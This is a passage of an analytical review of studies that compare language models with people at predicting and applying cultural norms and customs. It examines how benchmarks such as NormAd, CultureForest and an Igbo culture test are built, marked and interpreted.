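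Comparing a model with typical locals is more useful for most purposes, because it shows whether someone in Peru could rely on the model as they would on a neighbour. The best argument for this comparison is that customs consist of what ordinary people do and expect, so ordinary people are the natural standard. The difficulty is finding a typical sample. One that matches the country's mix of ages, regions, languages and education levels would be much closer to typical than five people with Prolific accounts, and researchers could publish a score for each group alongside the average. They would also have to decide whether people answer about the whole country or only about customs from their own part of it, which made a 12-point difference in the minority group example.

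Local experts, such as folklorists or experienced guides, are the right comparison for a model that would replace specialist advice, for instance to a film-maker or a hospital. They know how customs vary within a country, including minority customs that a national sample would miss, and can recognise when a question has no single answer. Experts can lose marks for this knowledge if the answer key is based on an ordinary majority vote, as the folklorist did in the village example, so a test that uses them as its standard also needs a key that experts have checked. The choice between experts and other locals does not always change the conclusion. In KULTURE Bench, both groups of Korean students outscored the models. The choice matters most when a model scores between the two groups, because it would then be better than a typical local but not good enough to replace the specialist.

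## Comparing models and individuals as predictors of survey averages

Models have outscored people by the widest margins on tests whose answer key is a survey average. The margin depends on whether people gave their own opinions or estimated everyone else's, and on whether the model is compared with one person or with the average of several people.

### GPT-4.5 against 555 Americans

Strimling and colleagues compared four models with the 555 participants in their American survey, using scenarios such as playing cards in church and flirting during a job interview. They measured each error on the survey's 0-to-9 scale. GPT-4.5 was closer to the mean ratings than any participant was.

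| Model | Participants beaten, whole numbers | Participants beaten, decimals allowed | Error, whole numbers | Error, decimals allowed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 | 99.6% | 100.0% | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 98.7% | 99.5% | 0.85 | 0.76 |
| GPT-5 | 97.8% | 99.1% | 0.88 | 0.81 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 96.0% | 98.0% | 0.95 | 0.87 |

The paper's abstract reports GPT-4.5's score using decimal predictions but the other models' scores using whole-number predictions. Whole numbers allow a fairer comparison with participants, who had to choose a point on the scale and so could get no closer than 0.4 to a mean of 6.4. With whole-number predictions, about two of the 555 participants did better than GPT-4.5, which barely changes the result.

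The models tended to make the same mistakes. Across all 555 scenarios, the correlations between two models' errors ranged from 0.29 to 0.60. People rated reading in church 6.53 on average, and three of the four models rated it far lower, perhaps because their ratings reflected reading a novel while the participants were thinking of a hymn book. All four models rated kissing at the movies too high (people averaged 4.57, the models 6.11 to 7.53) and mumbling at the movies too low. Strimling and colleagues suggest that films show more kissing in cinemas than real audiences tolerate, and that mumbling is the politest way to talk during a film.

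Sampling error in the survey explains a little of that correlation. Each mean is based on about 40 ratings, and if those 40 people happened to be unusually strict, every model will seem too lenient. But sampling error can't explain most of the correlation. If individual ratings have a standard deviation of 2 points, the standard error of each mean is only about 0.3 points, and several of the shared errors exceed 2 points.

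### Why one person loses to an average

The participants' answers define the correct ones, so Haggstrom (2025), in *LLM knowledge of social norms*, describes the comparison as rigged in favour of people. This helps an individual participant very little, because each one supplies only about a fortieth of each mean. Participants also gave their own views instead of predicting the average, so someone who saw nothing wrong with swearing at a party lost points even if they knew exactly how many others would object.

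Suppose that people's ratings of a scenario are normally distributed around the mean with a standard deviation of 1.0. One person's typical error, measured as the root mean square, is then also 1.0. If a model's prediction for one scenario is 0.5 away from the mean, 62% of people are further away. Over 50 scenarios, people's lucky and unlucky answers even out, and a model with a typical error of 0.5 has a lower typical error than practically everyone.

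Averaging people's answers cancels much of their error. The average of n randomly chosen people has a typical error of 1.0/√n, which is 0.5 for four people and 0.45 for five. The average of five people is therefore typically more accurate than a model that outperforms almost every individual. A small group may well outperform GPT-4.5 too. If the typical American participant was 1.6 points from the mean, the average of six participants would have been slightly more accurate than the model.

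Such a model can look superhuman when ranked among individuals, even if its answers are worth only as much as those of a small panel of people. *How Many Human Survey Respondents is a Large Language Model Worth?* (2025) proposes measuring a model by the number of real respondents that its simulated answers can replace. According to the paper, generating too many simulated answers can be misleading, because it makes the margin of error around the model's average tiny even though that average may not be close to the population's.

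Averaging has the same effect on real survey answers. In *Synthetic social data* (Ivetta, Moradbakhti and Calvo, 2025), six models answered 15 World Values Survey questions in the role of people from Argentina, China, the United Kingdom and the United States. The researchers then drew respondents at random and checked whether their average or the models' was closer to the population mean. A single respondent was closer in 47.5% of cases, the average of two in 60.8%, the average of 16 in more than 86% and the average of 128 in 97.6%.

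If the models were always off by about 0.64 standard deviations of people's answers, a single respondent would win 47.5% of the time and 16 respondents would win 99% of the time. The 16 respondents won less often than that, so the models were probably very close on some questions and far off on others. One of the 15 questions, which asks people to compare their standard of living with their parents', has no meaningful average because its answers are coded 1 for better off, 2 for worse off and 3 for about the same.

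### When people estimate the norm

The comparison is fairer when people are given the same task as the models. The same four researchers did this in *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), where 320 people and six models estimated the American averages for the 555 scenarios. The models still clearly outperformed the average person. People often gave extreme right-or-wrong answers even though the question was about a population average, which produces large errors when opinion is divided and the average lies near the middle of the scale.

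So the models' advantage over individuals does not arise only because people were asked for their own opinions. Their advantage over groups is much less certain. Averaging estimates greatly improved accuracy for people, who made different errors, but helped little for models, whose errors were similar. Combining people's and models' estimates produced substantially better predictions than using either alone.

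Extending the earlier example shows why. Suppose each person's estimate of the norm has a bias of 0.3 that everyone shares and a personal error of 0.8. Averaging reduces only the personal error, so the average of n people's estimates has a typical error of √(0.3² + 0.8²/n).

| Prediction | Typical error |
|---|---|
| One person's own rating | 1.00 |
| One person's estimate of the norm | 0.85 |
| One model | 0.50 |
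| Average of five people's estimates | 0.47 |
| Average of 100 people's estimates | 0.31 |
| Midpoint between the model and the five people's average | 0.34 |

The midpoint does well because the example assumes that the model's errors are unrelated to people's. In this example, combining five people with the model helps almost as much as recruiting another 95 people. Adding more models helps less. In the 2025 study, the models' errors had an average correlation of about 0.5. Pooling six equally good models with that correlation would reduce the typical error by about a quarter, compared with 59% for six people with independent errors. *Wisdom from Diversity* describes a similar limit on a different task, responses to headlines chosen to provoke bias, where simply averaging several models could make the bias worse.

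Averaging more people's guesses does not remove the bias they share, which can be large. *Large language models accurately predict public perceptions of support for climate action* (Powdthavee and Geiger, 2026) cites a survey of 125 countries in which 69% of people were willing to give 1% of their income to help address climate change, but people believed that only 43% were, an error of 26 points. The shared bias is probably smaller for everyday manners, because anyone can see how passengers react to singing on a bus, while people seldom see whether others are willing to donate.

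### Giving both sides the same questions

In *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2026) asked people and models for their own view of 4,407 statements and for what most people think of them. The statements ranged from the obvious ("A grain of sand is very small") to the debatable ("Eighty percent of success is showing up"). Each of 2,046 people judged 50 statements. The score combined how often a respondent agreed with the majority and how often they correctly predicted the majority's view.

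The models did much worse than in the norm studies. The best of the 35, Mixtral-8x22B, outscored 64.5% of people, and 25 scored below the human median. Many of the models were already old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and the Claude 3 family, so the ranking is weak evidence about current ones.

The scoring probably also accounts for some of the contrast. On a yes/no question, a person who agrees with the majority gets full credit. On a scale from 0 to 9, two people who both think a behaviour is rude can rate it 0 and 4, and both lose points if the mean is 2. A predictor that always answers near the middle of people's responses therefore has a large advantage on the scale but almost none on the yes/no question.

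People had a small advantage of their own, because their votes helped decide the majority they were scored against. Nguyen and colleagues tried another form of the score to deal with this and got similar results. A harder problem is that only about 23 people judged each statement. For example, 12 of 21 agreed that success is mostly showing up, and another 21 people could easily have gone the other way. A respondent who lost credit on that statement may still have judged correctly what most people think.

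### The same test in 90 societies

All the norm studies so far used American averages. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025) describes the Global Study of Everyday Norms, which makes it possible to test predictions for other countries. Participants rated behaviours such as arguing in a library on a six-point scale, which the researchers converted to run from −2.5 (extremely inappropriate) to 2.5. They recruited participants through email, social media and survey companies. The average age was 27 and at least 55% of the participants were students, so the national averages mainly reflect the views of young, educated people.

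Eriksson and colleagues asked four models to estimate the average rating that respondents from each of the 90 societies would give each of the 150 scenarios. They checked the estimates with two kinds of correlation. The correlation within a society measures how well a model predicts which behaviours people there, such as Peruvians, find more acceptable than others. The correlation across societies measures how well the model predicts, for each scenario, in which societies people find the behaviour more acceptable.

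| Model | Correlation within societies | Correlation across societies | Estimated variation between societies, as a share of measured variation | Respondents beaten in their own society |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.86 | 0.27 | 49% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.24 | 43% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.83 | 0.23 | 47% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.87 | 0.33 | 47% | 58% |

The models were good at the first task and poor at the second. Correcting for noise in the survey and in the models' answers raised the cross-society correlations only to between 0.26 and 0.40. The models also underestimated the variation between societies, putting it at less than half the measured amount.

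The last column shows that the American result does not hold in every society. Respondents and models were compared on how closely they matched the average ratings in the respondents' own society. On average, the models beat between 46% and 82% of respondents, but a model's share could be below 10% in some societies and above 90% in others. The models exaggerated the contrast between acceptable and unacceptable behaviour and set their ratings too low overall. Both faults increase the distance from the averages but leave the within-society correlation high. Claude showed both faults least and beat the most respondents.

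### Kissing, languages and students

The models predicted survey averages much better for some behaviours than for others. Across societies, GPT-5's estimates correlated with the survey averages at 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but at 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. All four models did better on behaviours that respondents tended to call vulgar. Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people write more openly about how societies differ on these behaviours, which would give the models more to learn from.

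Another possible explanation comes from the 2025 survey, which found that societies with more individualistic morality were more permissive about vulgar behaviour in particular. A model could place countries in roughly the right order on kissing based only on how socially conservative each one is, but that information would not help much with newspapers. The study's data cannot separate the two explanations, and they cover only 15 behaviours.

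Using local languages helped modestly, raising the cross-society correlations by 0.04 to 0.12 in a test with 16 societies and 30 scenarios. The models' estimates also differed more between societies, though the larger differences were not always more accurate. In a smaller test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, using each country's language raised the variation in Claude's estimates from 41% to 80% of the measured amount, but the estimates followed the real differences no better. Algerians and Saudis had answered the same Arabic questionnaire, and no model recovered the difference between them in either English or Arabic.

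The large share of students does not seem to explain the poor results. In 54 societies with enough student respondents, the students' averages and the full samples' averages correlated at 0.98. When the researchers asked GPT-5 about university students, its correlation with the students' averages was 0.30, compared with 0.28 when they asked about people in general.

Inattentive respondents are a more serious concern. Only 15,599 of the 25,422 participants passed the survey's attention checks, and the pass rate varied greatly between societies. Suppose that attentive people in two societies both rate a behaviour at 2.0, but 10% of respondents in one society and 40% in the other answer at random. The averages will be 1.8 and 1.2, a gap of 0.6 between societies with identical norms. This gap is about the same size as the typical standard deviation between societies in the survey, and cultural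 knowledge would not help a model predict it.

This example is deliberately severe, because not everyone who fails an attention check answers at random. The survey's measures of belief in God and of values such as gender equality correlate at 0.73 to 0.85 with those from nationally representative surveys, so it does capture real differences. Still, repeating the comparison with only attentive respondents would show how much of the models' apparent error comes from the data.

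### Why a good score in every society can hide ignorance of the differences

A model can be accurate within societies and inaccurate across them, because most of what makes behaviour acceptable is common to all societies. Nearly everyone thinks laughing at a party is fine and arguing in a library is not. The following invented ratings show how accurate a model could be with only this common knowledge.

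| Scenario | Society A | Society B | Society C | Model's estimate for all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laughing at a party | 2.1 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 1.8 |
| Eating on a bus | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.6 | 0.0 |
| Arguing in a library | −1.6 | −2.2 | −1.9 | −1.9 |

The model's estimates correlate at more than 0.96 with the averages in each society, and its average error is 0.27. If people's ratings spread around their society's average with a standard deviation of 1.0, one person's average error is about 0.8. The model would then predict the averages more accurately than nearly everyone in all three societies, even though its estimates reflect none of the differences between them. For example, a traveller from A could not learn from the estimates that eating on a bus is more acceptable in C.

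Real models do distinguish between societies, but only weakly. Making their estimates more varied would make them less accurate, because when a predictor is uncertain, the most accurate estimates stay close to the overall average. A model whose estimates correlate at 0.27 with the real differences would minimise its squared error by showing about 27% of the real variation, and GPT-5 shows 49%. When one of these models' estimates for two societies differ by a full point, the survey results differ by only about 0.5 to 0.7 points on average. The estimates vary too little mainly because the models are poor at predicting which societies differ. The low variation is a separate problem for anyone using the estimates to judge how diverse the world's norms are.

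The models also had difficulty predicting changes over time. Eriksson and colleagues asked them how norms had changed in 26 societies that had also been surveyed about 20 years earlier. Gemini got the direction right for 65% of scenarios, compared with 56% for a rule of always predicting that a behaviour had become more acceptable. The other three models did worse than this rule.

Models can predict differences between countries better when given relevant figures. Respondents in the climate survey had guessed what percentage of other people would contribute, and Powdthavee and Geiger had four models predict each country's average guess. Claude 3.5 Haiku was off by an average of 7.6 percentage points when given only the country's name, and by 5.4 when also given the share of people who were actually willing to contribute. Attaching the wrong country names to the figures made almost no difference,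 and with all the figures Claude was about as accurate as an ordinary regression, so knowledge of particular countries contributed little to its accuracy with them.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) tested whether four models could predict individual respondents' answers rather than survey averages. On an American survey, none beat a simple lookup based on demographic groups, and on the World Values Survey, all scored well below it. A model can therefore be close to a country's average and still add nothing to what a citizen's age, sex or education would suggest.

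### The missing human test

Nobody has given people the cross-society task. Respondents in the Global Study of Everyday Norms rated behaviour in their own society, and the comparison in the table's last column is also within that society. The correlations of 0.23 to 0.33 show that the models make large errors, but not that people would make smaller ones. Most people would probably struggle to say whether Chileans or Vietnamese are more tolerant of singing on a bus.

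In a fair test, people in several countries would estimate other societies' averages, using the same instructions and scale as the models. Researchers could report the accuracy of individuals and of groups, and compare both with a simple guess such as the regional average. People who have lived in two of the societies have the best chance of beating a model, and they would need to answer only about those two.

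## Whether the questions and formats support conclusions about cultural knowledge

Even when a comparison tests the right people on exactly the model's task, it can mislead if the questions do not measure cultural knowledge. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what its makers say it measures. A test of Egyptian etiquette has low construct validity if people unfamiliar with Egypt can pass by reading carefully, or if Egyptians fail because they misunderstand an answer option.

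NormAd, a test of etiquette from 75 countries, has both problems. Rao, Yerukola and colleagues (2024) used GPT-4 to turn advice from the Cultural Atlas, an Australian educational website, into 2,633 short stories. In one, Michael clears his plate at a friend's dinner party to show how much he enjoyed the meal. The test taker judges whether this was acceptable, answering yes, no or neither.

The stories never name a country, so the test taker also gets one of three forms of context. For Michael's story, the most detailed form is a rule that guests should leave a little food on the plate. The next is a general value, appreciation of the host's effort, along with the country's name, Egypt. The last is only the country's name. Anyone who sees the rule can tell that Michael broke it without knowing anything about Egypt, but someone who sees only the country's name has to know the custom.

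### Who took NormAd

Rao and colleagues' summary says that people scored above 95% and models below 82% with the rule, and that people scored above 90% and models below 60% with less context. GPT-4 scored 87.6% with the rule, but the summary apparently leaves it out, perhaps because GPT-4 had written the stories. The models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores don't describe current models.

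The human scores come from at most 11 graduate students.

| Context | People | Stories | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule | 2 from India | 480 from all regions | 95.6% |
| Value and country | 3 each from India, China and South Korea | 12 about each group's own country | 91.6% |
| Country only | None | None | None |

The two Indian students could judge stories from every part of the world because they had the rules in front of them. Their 95.6% score measures how well they compared a story with a rule, and Rao and colleagues acknowledge that providing the rule reduces the task to this comparison. A lower model score reflects a problem with reading or with the answer options rather than ignorance of a culture, though that problem may matter a good deal to the model's users.

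The 91.6% is a better measure of cultural knowledge, but it rests on only 36 stories. Getting 33 of them right is compatible with a true rate from about 78% to 97%. The score also comes from three-person panels voting on each story. The students' agreement, corrected for chance, averaged 0.63, which means two students from the same country gave the same answer to about three quarters of the stories. Together with the panels' score, this implies that the average student got roughly 79% to 85% right. That is still far above the 59% to 63% of the best models, although the models answered questions about all 75 countries and the students only about their own. The 60% accuracy reported for the South Koreans on unacceptable actions also looks wrong, because the design implies that there were four such stories, and no number of correct answers out of four gives 60%.

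No human participants took the version of the test that gives only a country name, which depends most on knowing customs. Rao and colleagues nevertheless extend the human score from the value-and-country version across the country-only results in their chart.

A separate group of 69 people from the United States, Mexico and India validated the test. For each of 300 stories, three of them judged whether the key's answer was right, and the majority accepted 87% of the answers. This figure measures the quality of the key and is not a human score, because agreeing with a proposed answer is a different task from choosing one. The other 13% could reflect faulty answers or hasty checking, though the two students' 95.6% suggests that haste explains most of it.

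### What "Neutral" means in NormAd

About 30% of NormAd's stories have the answer "Neutral", which test takers give by choosing "neither". Singh, Pathak and colleagues (2026) point out in *When "Neutral" Means Irrelevant* that this answer means the norm has nothing to do with the story, because Rao and colleagues made these items by pairing a story with a norm from another part of the world. The models' instructions did not explain this, and most readers would take "Neutral" to mean that the behaviour is neither good nor bad, or that opinions differ.

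In one such story, a guest greets her host and thanks her before leaving. The rule paired with it is about dressing neatly, so the answer is "Neutral", which makes sense to someone who can see the rule. A test taker who sees only the country name, Peru, would sensibly answer that thanking a host is acceptable, but that answer counts as wrong.

Singh and colleagues tested seven models on a corrected version of the test with 2,615 stories. With the rule supplied, the models' results can be compared with the two students' results for each type of answer. The last column gives the average of the three types because the students' sample was spread evenly over them.

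| | Acceptable | Unacceptable | Neutral | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two students | 96% | 92% | 98% | 95.6% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 96.3% | 96.9% | 84.1% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 98.3% | 96.2% | 71.8% | 88.8% |
| Mistral 7B | 98.0% | 92.7% | 26.6% | 72.4% |

Even Mistral 7B, a small and old model, did as well as the students when the rule applied to the story. The students' entire lead over all three models comes from the "Neutral" stories. Part of that lead could exist because people and models understood the word "neither" differently. Two Indian graduate students also helped check the test's rules and values while Rao and colleagues were building it. If the same two students later took the test, they already knew what "Neutral" meant.

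The effect of changing the instructions supports this explanation. When Singh and colleagues defined all three answers, the models' average accuracy with the rule rose from 78% to about 87%, judging by the published results for each type of story. That 9-point gain is as large as the gap by which GPT-4 trailed people in 2024. Defining only "neither" helped much less, because the models then overused it and got more of the other stories wrong. Adding a vague sentence with no definitions also made them choose "neither" more often, so some of the improvement comes from permission to use the option rather than from understanding it.

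With only a country name, the definitions made no difference to average accuracy. To find out why, Singh and colleagues split the task into two questions, whether the norm applies to the story and, if so, whether the action follows it. They scored both with Youden's J. For the first question, J is the share of irrelevant norms that a model rejects minus the share of relevant norms that it rejects. J is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect answers.

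| Context | Does the norm apply? | Does the action follow it? |
|---|---|---|
| Rule | 0.63 | 0.88 |
| Value and country | 0.24 | 0.68 |
| Country only | 0.05 | 0.53 |

When the rule was removed, the models kept much of their ability to judge actions but could no longer determine whether the norm applied, which nobody could be expected to do without seeing it. A model that never answers "neither" can score at most 69.5% on the whole test. Given only the country name, Gemini got 94% of the stories with a relevant norm right, though its overall score was 65.3%. GPT-5.6 Luna got 80% of those stories right and 56% overall. It mostly erred on those stories by accepting actions marked unacceptable in the answer key, so that shortfall may well reflect missing knowledge.

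Splitting the task worked less well for the five small models. When they were shown the rule, their rate of answering that a norm did not apply was 38 points higher if the action broke the norm than if it followed it. They seem to have confused "irrelevant" with "wrong". Neither of the two stronger models showed this pattern.

The audit greatly weakens the original human lead in the version with the rule. It leaves the value-and-country result more open, because students recognised about 11 of 12 "Neutral" stories there, while Gemini recognised only 15%. People could apparently tell from the value that the norm was about something else. The country-only version has no human score for comparison. Singh and colleagues therefore claim only that the question lacks needed information, and they allow that missing cultural knowledge may also lower scores.

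### Knowing a custom and using it

A model can also have learned a convention and not follow it. Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026) tested this in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding* using units of measurement, for which a country's correct answer is seldom in dispute. A user might mention buying something at Fnac, a French shop, and later ask for the temperature on a thermometer marked in both Celsius and Fahrenheit. A model that has detected the clue should answer in Celsius.

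The test has 3,672 such conversations, with users from ten countries. The models correctly named the user's country about 80% of the time after one clue and almost always after two, but their choice of units improved much more slowly. When instructed to infer the user's background before answering, they chose units about as accurately as they identified the country. Evidently, they could identify the country and match units to it, but did not connect the two without prompting. All the models were small or inexpensive, such as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. The larger ones among them had less trouble, so the strongest current models may do better.

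Miao and colleagues also gave the conversations to people who had lived in the user's country for at least five of the past 15 years. They played the chatbot and chose units that suited the user. They got 91.2% right for users from their own target country and 75.0% for American users, whom the researchers had included so that the same unit would not always be correct.

Those scores leave out roughly a third of the answers. Miao and colleagues gave annotators about 1,320 conversations and kept the answers to 861. They discarded everything from annotators who "did not perform" the task and from those who got most of their questions wrong. For Israel, they removed 15 of 19 annotator assignments. If all the discarded answers were wrong, people got 58% right overall. The true figure must be somewhat higher, since the annotators who got most of their questions wrong still got some right.

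Miao and colleagues removed people who pasted in random text, which is reasonable, but they also removed people who ignored the clues and always used the units of the country where they now lived. Someone living in Chicago may have realised that the user was French and still answered in Fahrenheit, which is the mistake that the study found in models. The remaining answers are good evidence that the clues were clear, which is what the researchers wanted to check. But removing people who made this mistake leaves a poor basis for concluding that people apply what they know more reliably than models do.

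*CultureForest* separates knowing a norm from using it in another way. Each of its questions rests on three norms from the Cultural Atlas. In one question, a young Afghan man wants to greet a female cousin at a crowded family party. The wrong options have him offer his left hand, touch her shoulder or wink, and the correct one has him put his right hand on his chest. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 96.3% when it could choose among four options, but 50.6% when it had to judge each option separately and get all four right. GPT-5.2 fell from 92.4% to 53.3%.

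To test whether missing knowledge caused this, the researchers turned every norm into a statement and its opposite, and counted the norm as known only if a model accepted the first and rejected the second. Models did better on questions where they passed this check for at least two of the three norms. But GPT-5.2 passed it for the fewest norms among the leading models and still had the highest score on separate judgements. For the smallest models, passing the check made almost no difference. Putting all three norms into the prompt raised scores, but models still made mistakes.

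The researchers conclude that models have trouble reasoning with the knowledge they have. Another possibility is that the models' answers reflect a different standard for "appropriate" from the one in the answer key. The norm about touching allows friendly contact with relatives at home, and the party takes place in a private house, so a hand on a cousin's shoulder may seem acceptable to some Afghans. The option is also more difficult to reject when judged alone, as options are in the harder form of CulturalBench.

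Three experts checked *CultureForest* and agreed unanimously on 98% of their decisions. However, they were told to compare each option with the written norms and set their own knowledge aside. Their agreement therefore shows that the options match the norms, but not that Afghans would choose the same answers. No human score exists for any form of the test. If Afghans' scores also dropped by 40 points when they judged the options separately, the drop would come from the questions rather than from a weakness in the models.

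### Open answers and the people who mark them

Having test takers answer in their own words removes the clues in the options, but somebody has to mark the answers. *Do Language Models Understand Igbo Culture?* (Uzor, Lemofouet and colleagues, 2026) contains 296 questions, each in a multiple-choice and an open form, about the customs and proverbs of the Igbo, a people of southern Nigeria whose language has about 30 million speakers. On a sample of 59 questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash chose the right option 97.2% of the time, but only 26.0% of its written explanations were fully correct. The figures for GPT-4o mini were 87.0% and 2.3%. Both models are out of date, but they answered the same questions in both forms, so the difference is still evidence about the effect of the format.

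The multiple-choice version was probably too easy in English. Seven of the eight models, including a small Llama model, scored at least 96% on it. One question concerns a proverb about sharing resources with the extended family before the immediate family. In one wrong option, everyone must receive an equal portion, regardless of family position, for the sake of "absolute egalitarianism". Someone who has never heard of the proverb could reject that as an unlikely piece of traditional wisdom. Giving the questions to people who know nothing about the Igbo would show how often the options reveal the answer, much as the simple country-name rule did for CulturalBench.

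Scores on the open-ended questions depend heavily on who marks the answers. A native-speaking linguist and an automated judge, Gemini 2.0 Flash, each marked 1,238 answers from the other seven models, giving 0 to 2 points on each of four measures.

| Measure | Linguist | Automated judge |
|---|---|---|
| Cultural accuracy | 0.054 | 0.574 |
| Cultural depth | 0.054 | 0.510 |
| Quality of language | 1.494 | 1.580 |
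| Fit to the situation | 0.767 | 1.560 |

The automated judge and the linguist agreed closely about language but hardly at all about culture. For accuracy, the judge awarded 29% of the available points and the linguist awarded 3%. By the linguist's standard, the judge itself could correctly explain only about a quarter of the customs, so it was poorly equipped to catch other models' mistakes.

But no second native speaker marked the same answers as the linguist. For each of the 1,415 answers marked in the study, the linguist gave the same score for accuracy as for depth. Uzor and colleagues argue that an explanation cannot be rich if it is false. That accounts for the zeros, but one would still expect some answers to be accurate but brief. The linguist may have formed one overall judgement of each answer and entered it twice. Strict marking could also explain part of the gap between 97% and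 26%. Uzor and colleagues recognise the problem and plan to have two people mark the same answers.

No Igbo speakers took the test either, so nobody knows what score a good human answer would get. If the linguist gave typical Igbo adults half the points for accuracy, the adults would score far above these models. If the automated judge marked the models while the linguist marked the people, the gap would shrink by 26 points only because the markers were different. A fair comparison requires the same markers for both, and they should not know which answers came from people. Hiding this may be difficult, because length and polish often reveal that a model wrote an answer.

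The marking rules can also penalise good short answers. In the open form of *CultureForest*, a small trained model decides whether an answer follows, breaks or does not address each of the three norms, and an answer loses points for any norm it leaves out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke fewer than 1% of the norms and lost points almost entirely because it did not address about a quarter of them. An Afghan who replied "put your hand on your heart and say salaam" would also lose points for not mentioning that the man should avoid winking. This rule favours long answers, and models usually write more than people do.

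The trained marker matched human decisions on 81% to 86% of answers from models it had not seen. GPT-5.2, used as a judge, matched them on 61% to 81%. Errors of this size matter little when two scores are 40 points apart, but they can easily reverse a 5-point difference, especially if the marker is more lenient towards one style of writing.

### The language of the question

The language of a test can lower a score even when the test taker knows the custom. Llama 3.3 70B got 99.0% on the Igbo multiple-choice questions in English, but 46.1% when both the instructions and the questions were in Igbo. But Gemini 2.0 Flash did better in Igbo on the open questions, with its average for cultural accuracy rising from 0.24 in English to 0.78 in Igbo.

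Zhang, Fei and colleagues (2026), in *The Masked Advantage*, tried to measure the two effects separately. They gave about 80 models general questions and questions about local culture, each in English and in one of 13 other languages. The difference between a model's scores in the two languages on the general questions estimates how much better it handles English. On the cultural questions, the difference also reflects any advantage from asking about a culture in its own language, so subtracting the first difference from the second should leave only that advantage.

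These differences come from a Rasch model, a standard statistical model of tests in which the log-odds of a correct answer are the test taker's ability minus the question's difficulty. For Telugu and Nepali, switching from English to the local language lowered the models' ability by 1.22 on general questions but by only 0.27 on cultural ones. If a model has an 80% chance of answering a question correctly in English, its chance in the local language would fall to 54% for a general question and 75% for a cultural one. Relative to the drop on general questions, the local language therefore has an advantage of 1.22 − 0.27, or 0.95, on cultural ones.

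That advantage was positive in 98% of model-language combinations, but it often did not appear in the raw scores because the models' weaker grasp of the language outweighed it. Zhang and colleagues conclude that a poor result in a local language often reflects limited skill in the language more than missing knowledge of the culture.

Translation could also produce some of this pattern. Translators put the general questions from English into the other languages, and Claude Sonnet 4 translated the cultural questions from the local languages into English. If questions are slightly easier in their original wording, models would score better in English on the general questions and in the local language on the cultural ones, even if they could recall every fact equally well in both. Native speakers removed poor translations, which reduces the problem but cannot rule it out. Many of the cultural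 questions also came from published regional exams, and models may have been trained on the original text. Testing bilingual people on both versions would show whether translation makes the questions harder, since any extra difficulty would lower their scores too.

Language also affects human scores. CulturalBench's annotators worked in English, and a Peruvian who misreads an English question may lose a point despite knowing the answer. If the model answers in English, its best language, and people answer in their second language, the comparison favours the model. If everyone uses Quechua, it probably favours people by a wide margin. Either comparison can help someone plan a service in that language, but neither separates knowledge of customs from language ability.

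### The case for closed questions

Despite these problems, multiple-choice tests of culture are worth keeping, partly because they take less work to mark. Uzor and colleagues collected 78,144 multiple-choice answers with the options in their original order, and a computer could mark them all at once. For open answers, they had the resources for one linguist to mark 1,415. Multiple-choice questions also give the same result whoever marks them, so researchers can repeat a test the next year and know that a change in the score did not come from a new marker. These advantages also make it practical to test hundreds of people instead of a handful.

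A very low score on a closed test is often more informative than a high one. The options make the task easier, so a model that understands the question and still cannot pick the right answer probably does not know the custom. Wrong options can also show what kind of mistake the model makes. Uzor and colleagues labelled all 888 of their wrong options, for example as a Western assumption or as a practice of the Yoruba or Hausa, two other peoples of Nigeria. These labels help researchers distinguish a model that keeps choosing Yoruba customs from one that chooses at random.

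A low score may not show a lack of cultural knowledge, so the raw answers need checking. GPT-OSS 20B appeared to know little about the Igbo, scoring 45.9% without an assigned persona. But in 60.5% of its multiple-choice responses across the whole experiment, it reached its length limit while reasoning and gave no answer, which counted as wrong. When it did answer, it was right 97.0% of the time.

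Researchers can therefore start with a closed test to quickly find the models and countries with obvious gaps in knowledge. They can then use the limited time they have for marking on open answers from the models that did well, whose high scores might reflect either knowledge or good guessing.

### Rival explanations for a gap

Several explanations usually fit the result, whether the model scores below, level with or above people. Most of these explanations predict different outcomes in some further test.

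| Model's score | Possible explanation | Check |
|---|---|---|
| Below people | The model does not know the customs | Ask about each custom directly, in several wordings and languages |
| Below people | It knows them but does not apply them | Put the norm in the prompt and see whether the score recovers |
| Below people | It misunderstands an answer option | Define every option for both people and models |
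| Below people | A length limit cuts off its answers | Count the blank answers and repeat them with a higher limit |
| Below people | The human score comes from the people who made the key, or leaves out those who did badly | Test new people and report the score with and without exclusions |
| Level with people | They know about equally much | Compare their answers question by question, then add harder questions |
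| Level with people | The options give the answers away | Give the test to outsiders, and give the model the options without the question |
| Level with people | The model is better at one type of question and worse at another | Report a score for each type |
| Above people | The model knows more than the people tested | Have new local people and the model answer unpublished open questions, with local markers who do not know who wrote what |
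| Above people | It has learned the test or the reference work behind the key | Write new questions from interviews and compare the scores |
| Above people | The marker rewards long, fluent answers | Have several local people mark answers of similar length |
| Above people | People were careless or had a different task | Give both the same instructions, and pay people for accuracy |
| Above people | The key contains errors that the model shares | Have specialists examine questions where most people chose the same "wrong" answer |

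Checks that involve only the model can come first because they need no participants. Singh and colleagues compared 21 combinations of wording and context this way and traced the human lead when the rule is given to one answer option. Checks with people take more resources, but even a small study would improve on what exists. For NormAd, 50 people from each of three countries could judge the stories about their own country in which the norm applies, with only the country's name as context. Their answers would provide the first human score for the part of the test that depends most on knowing the customs.
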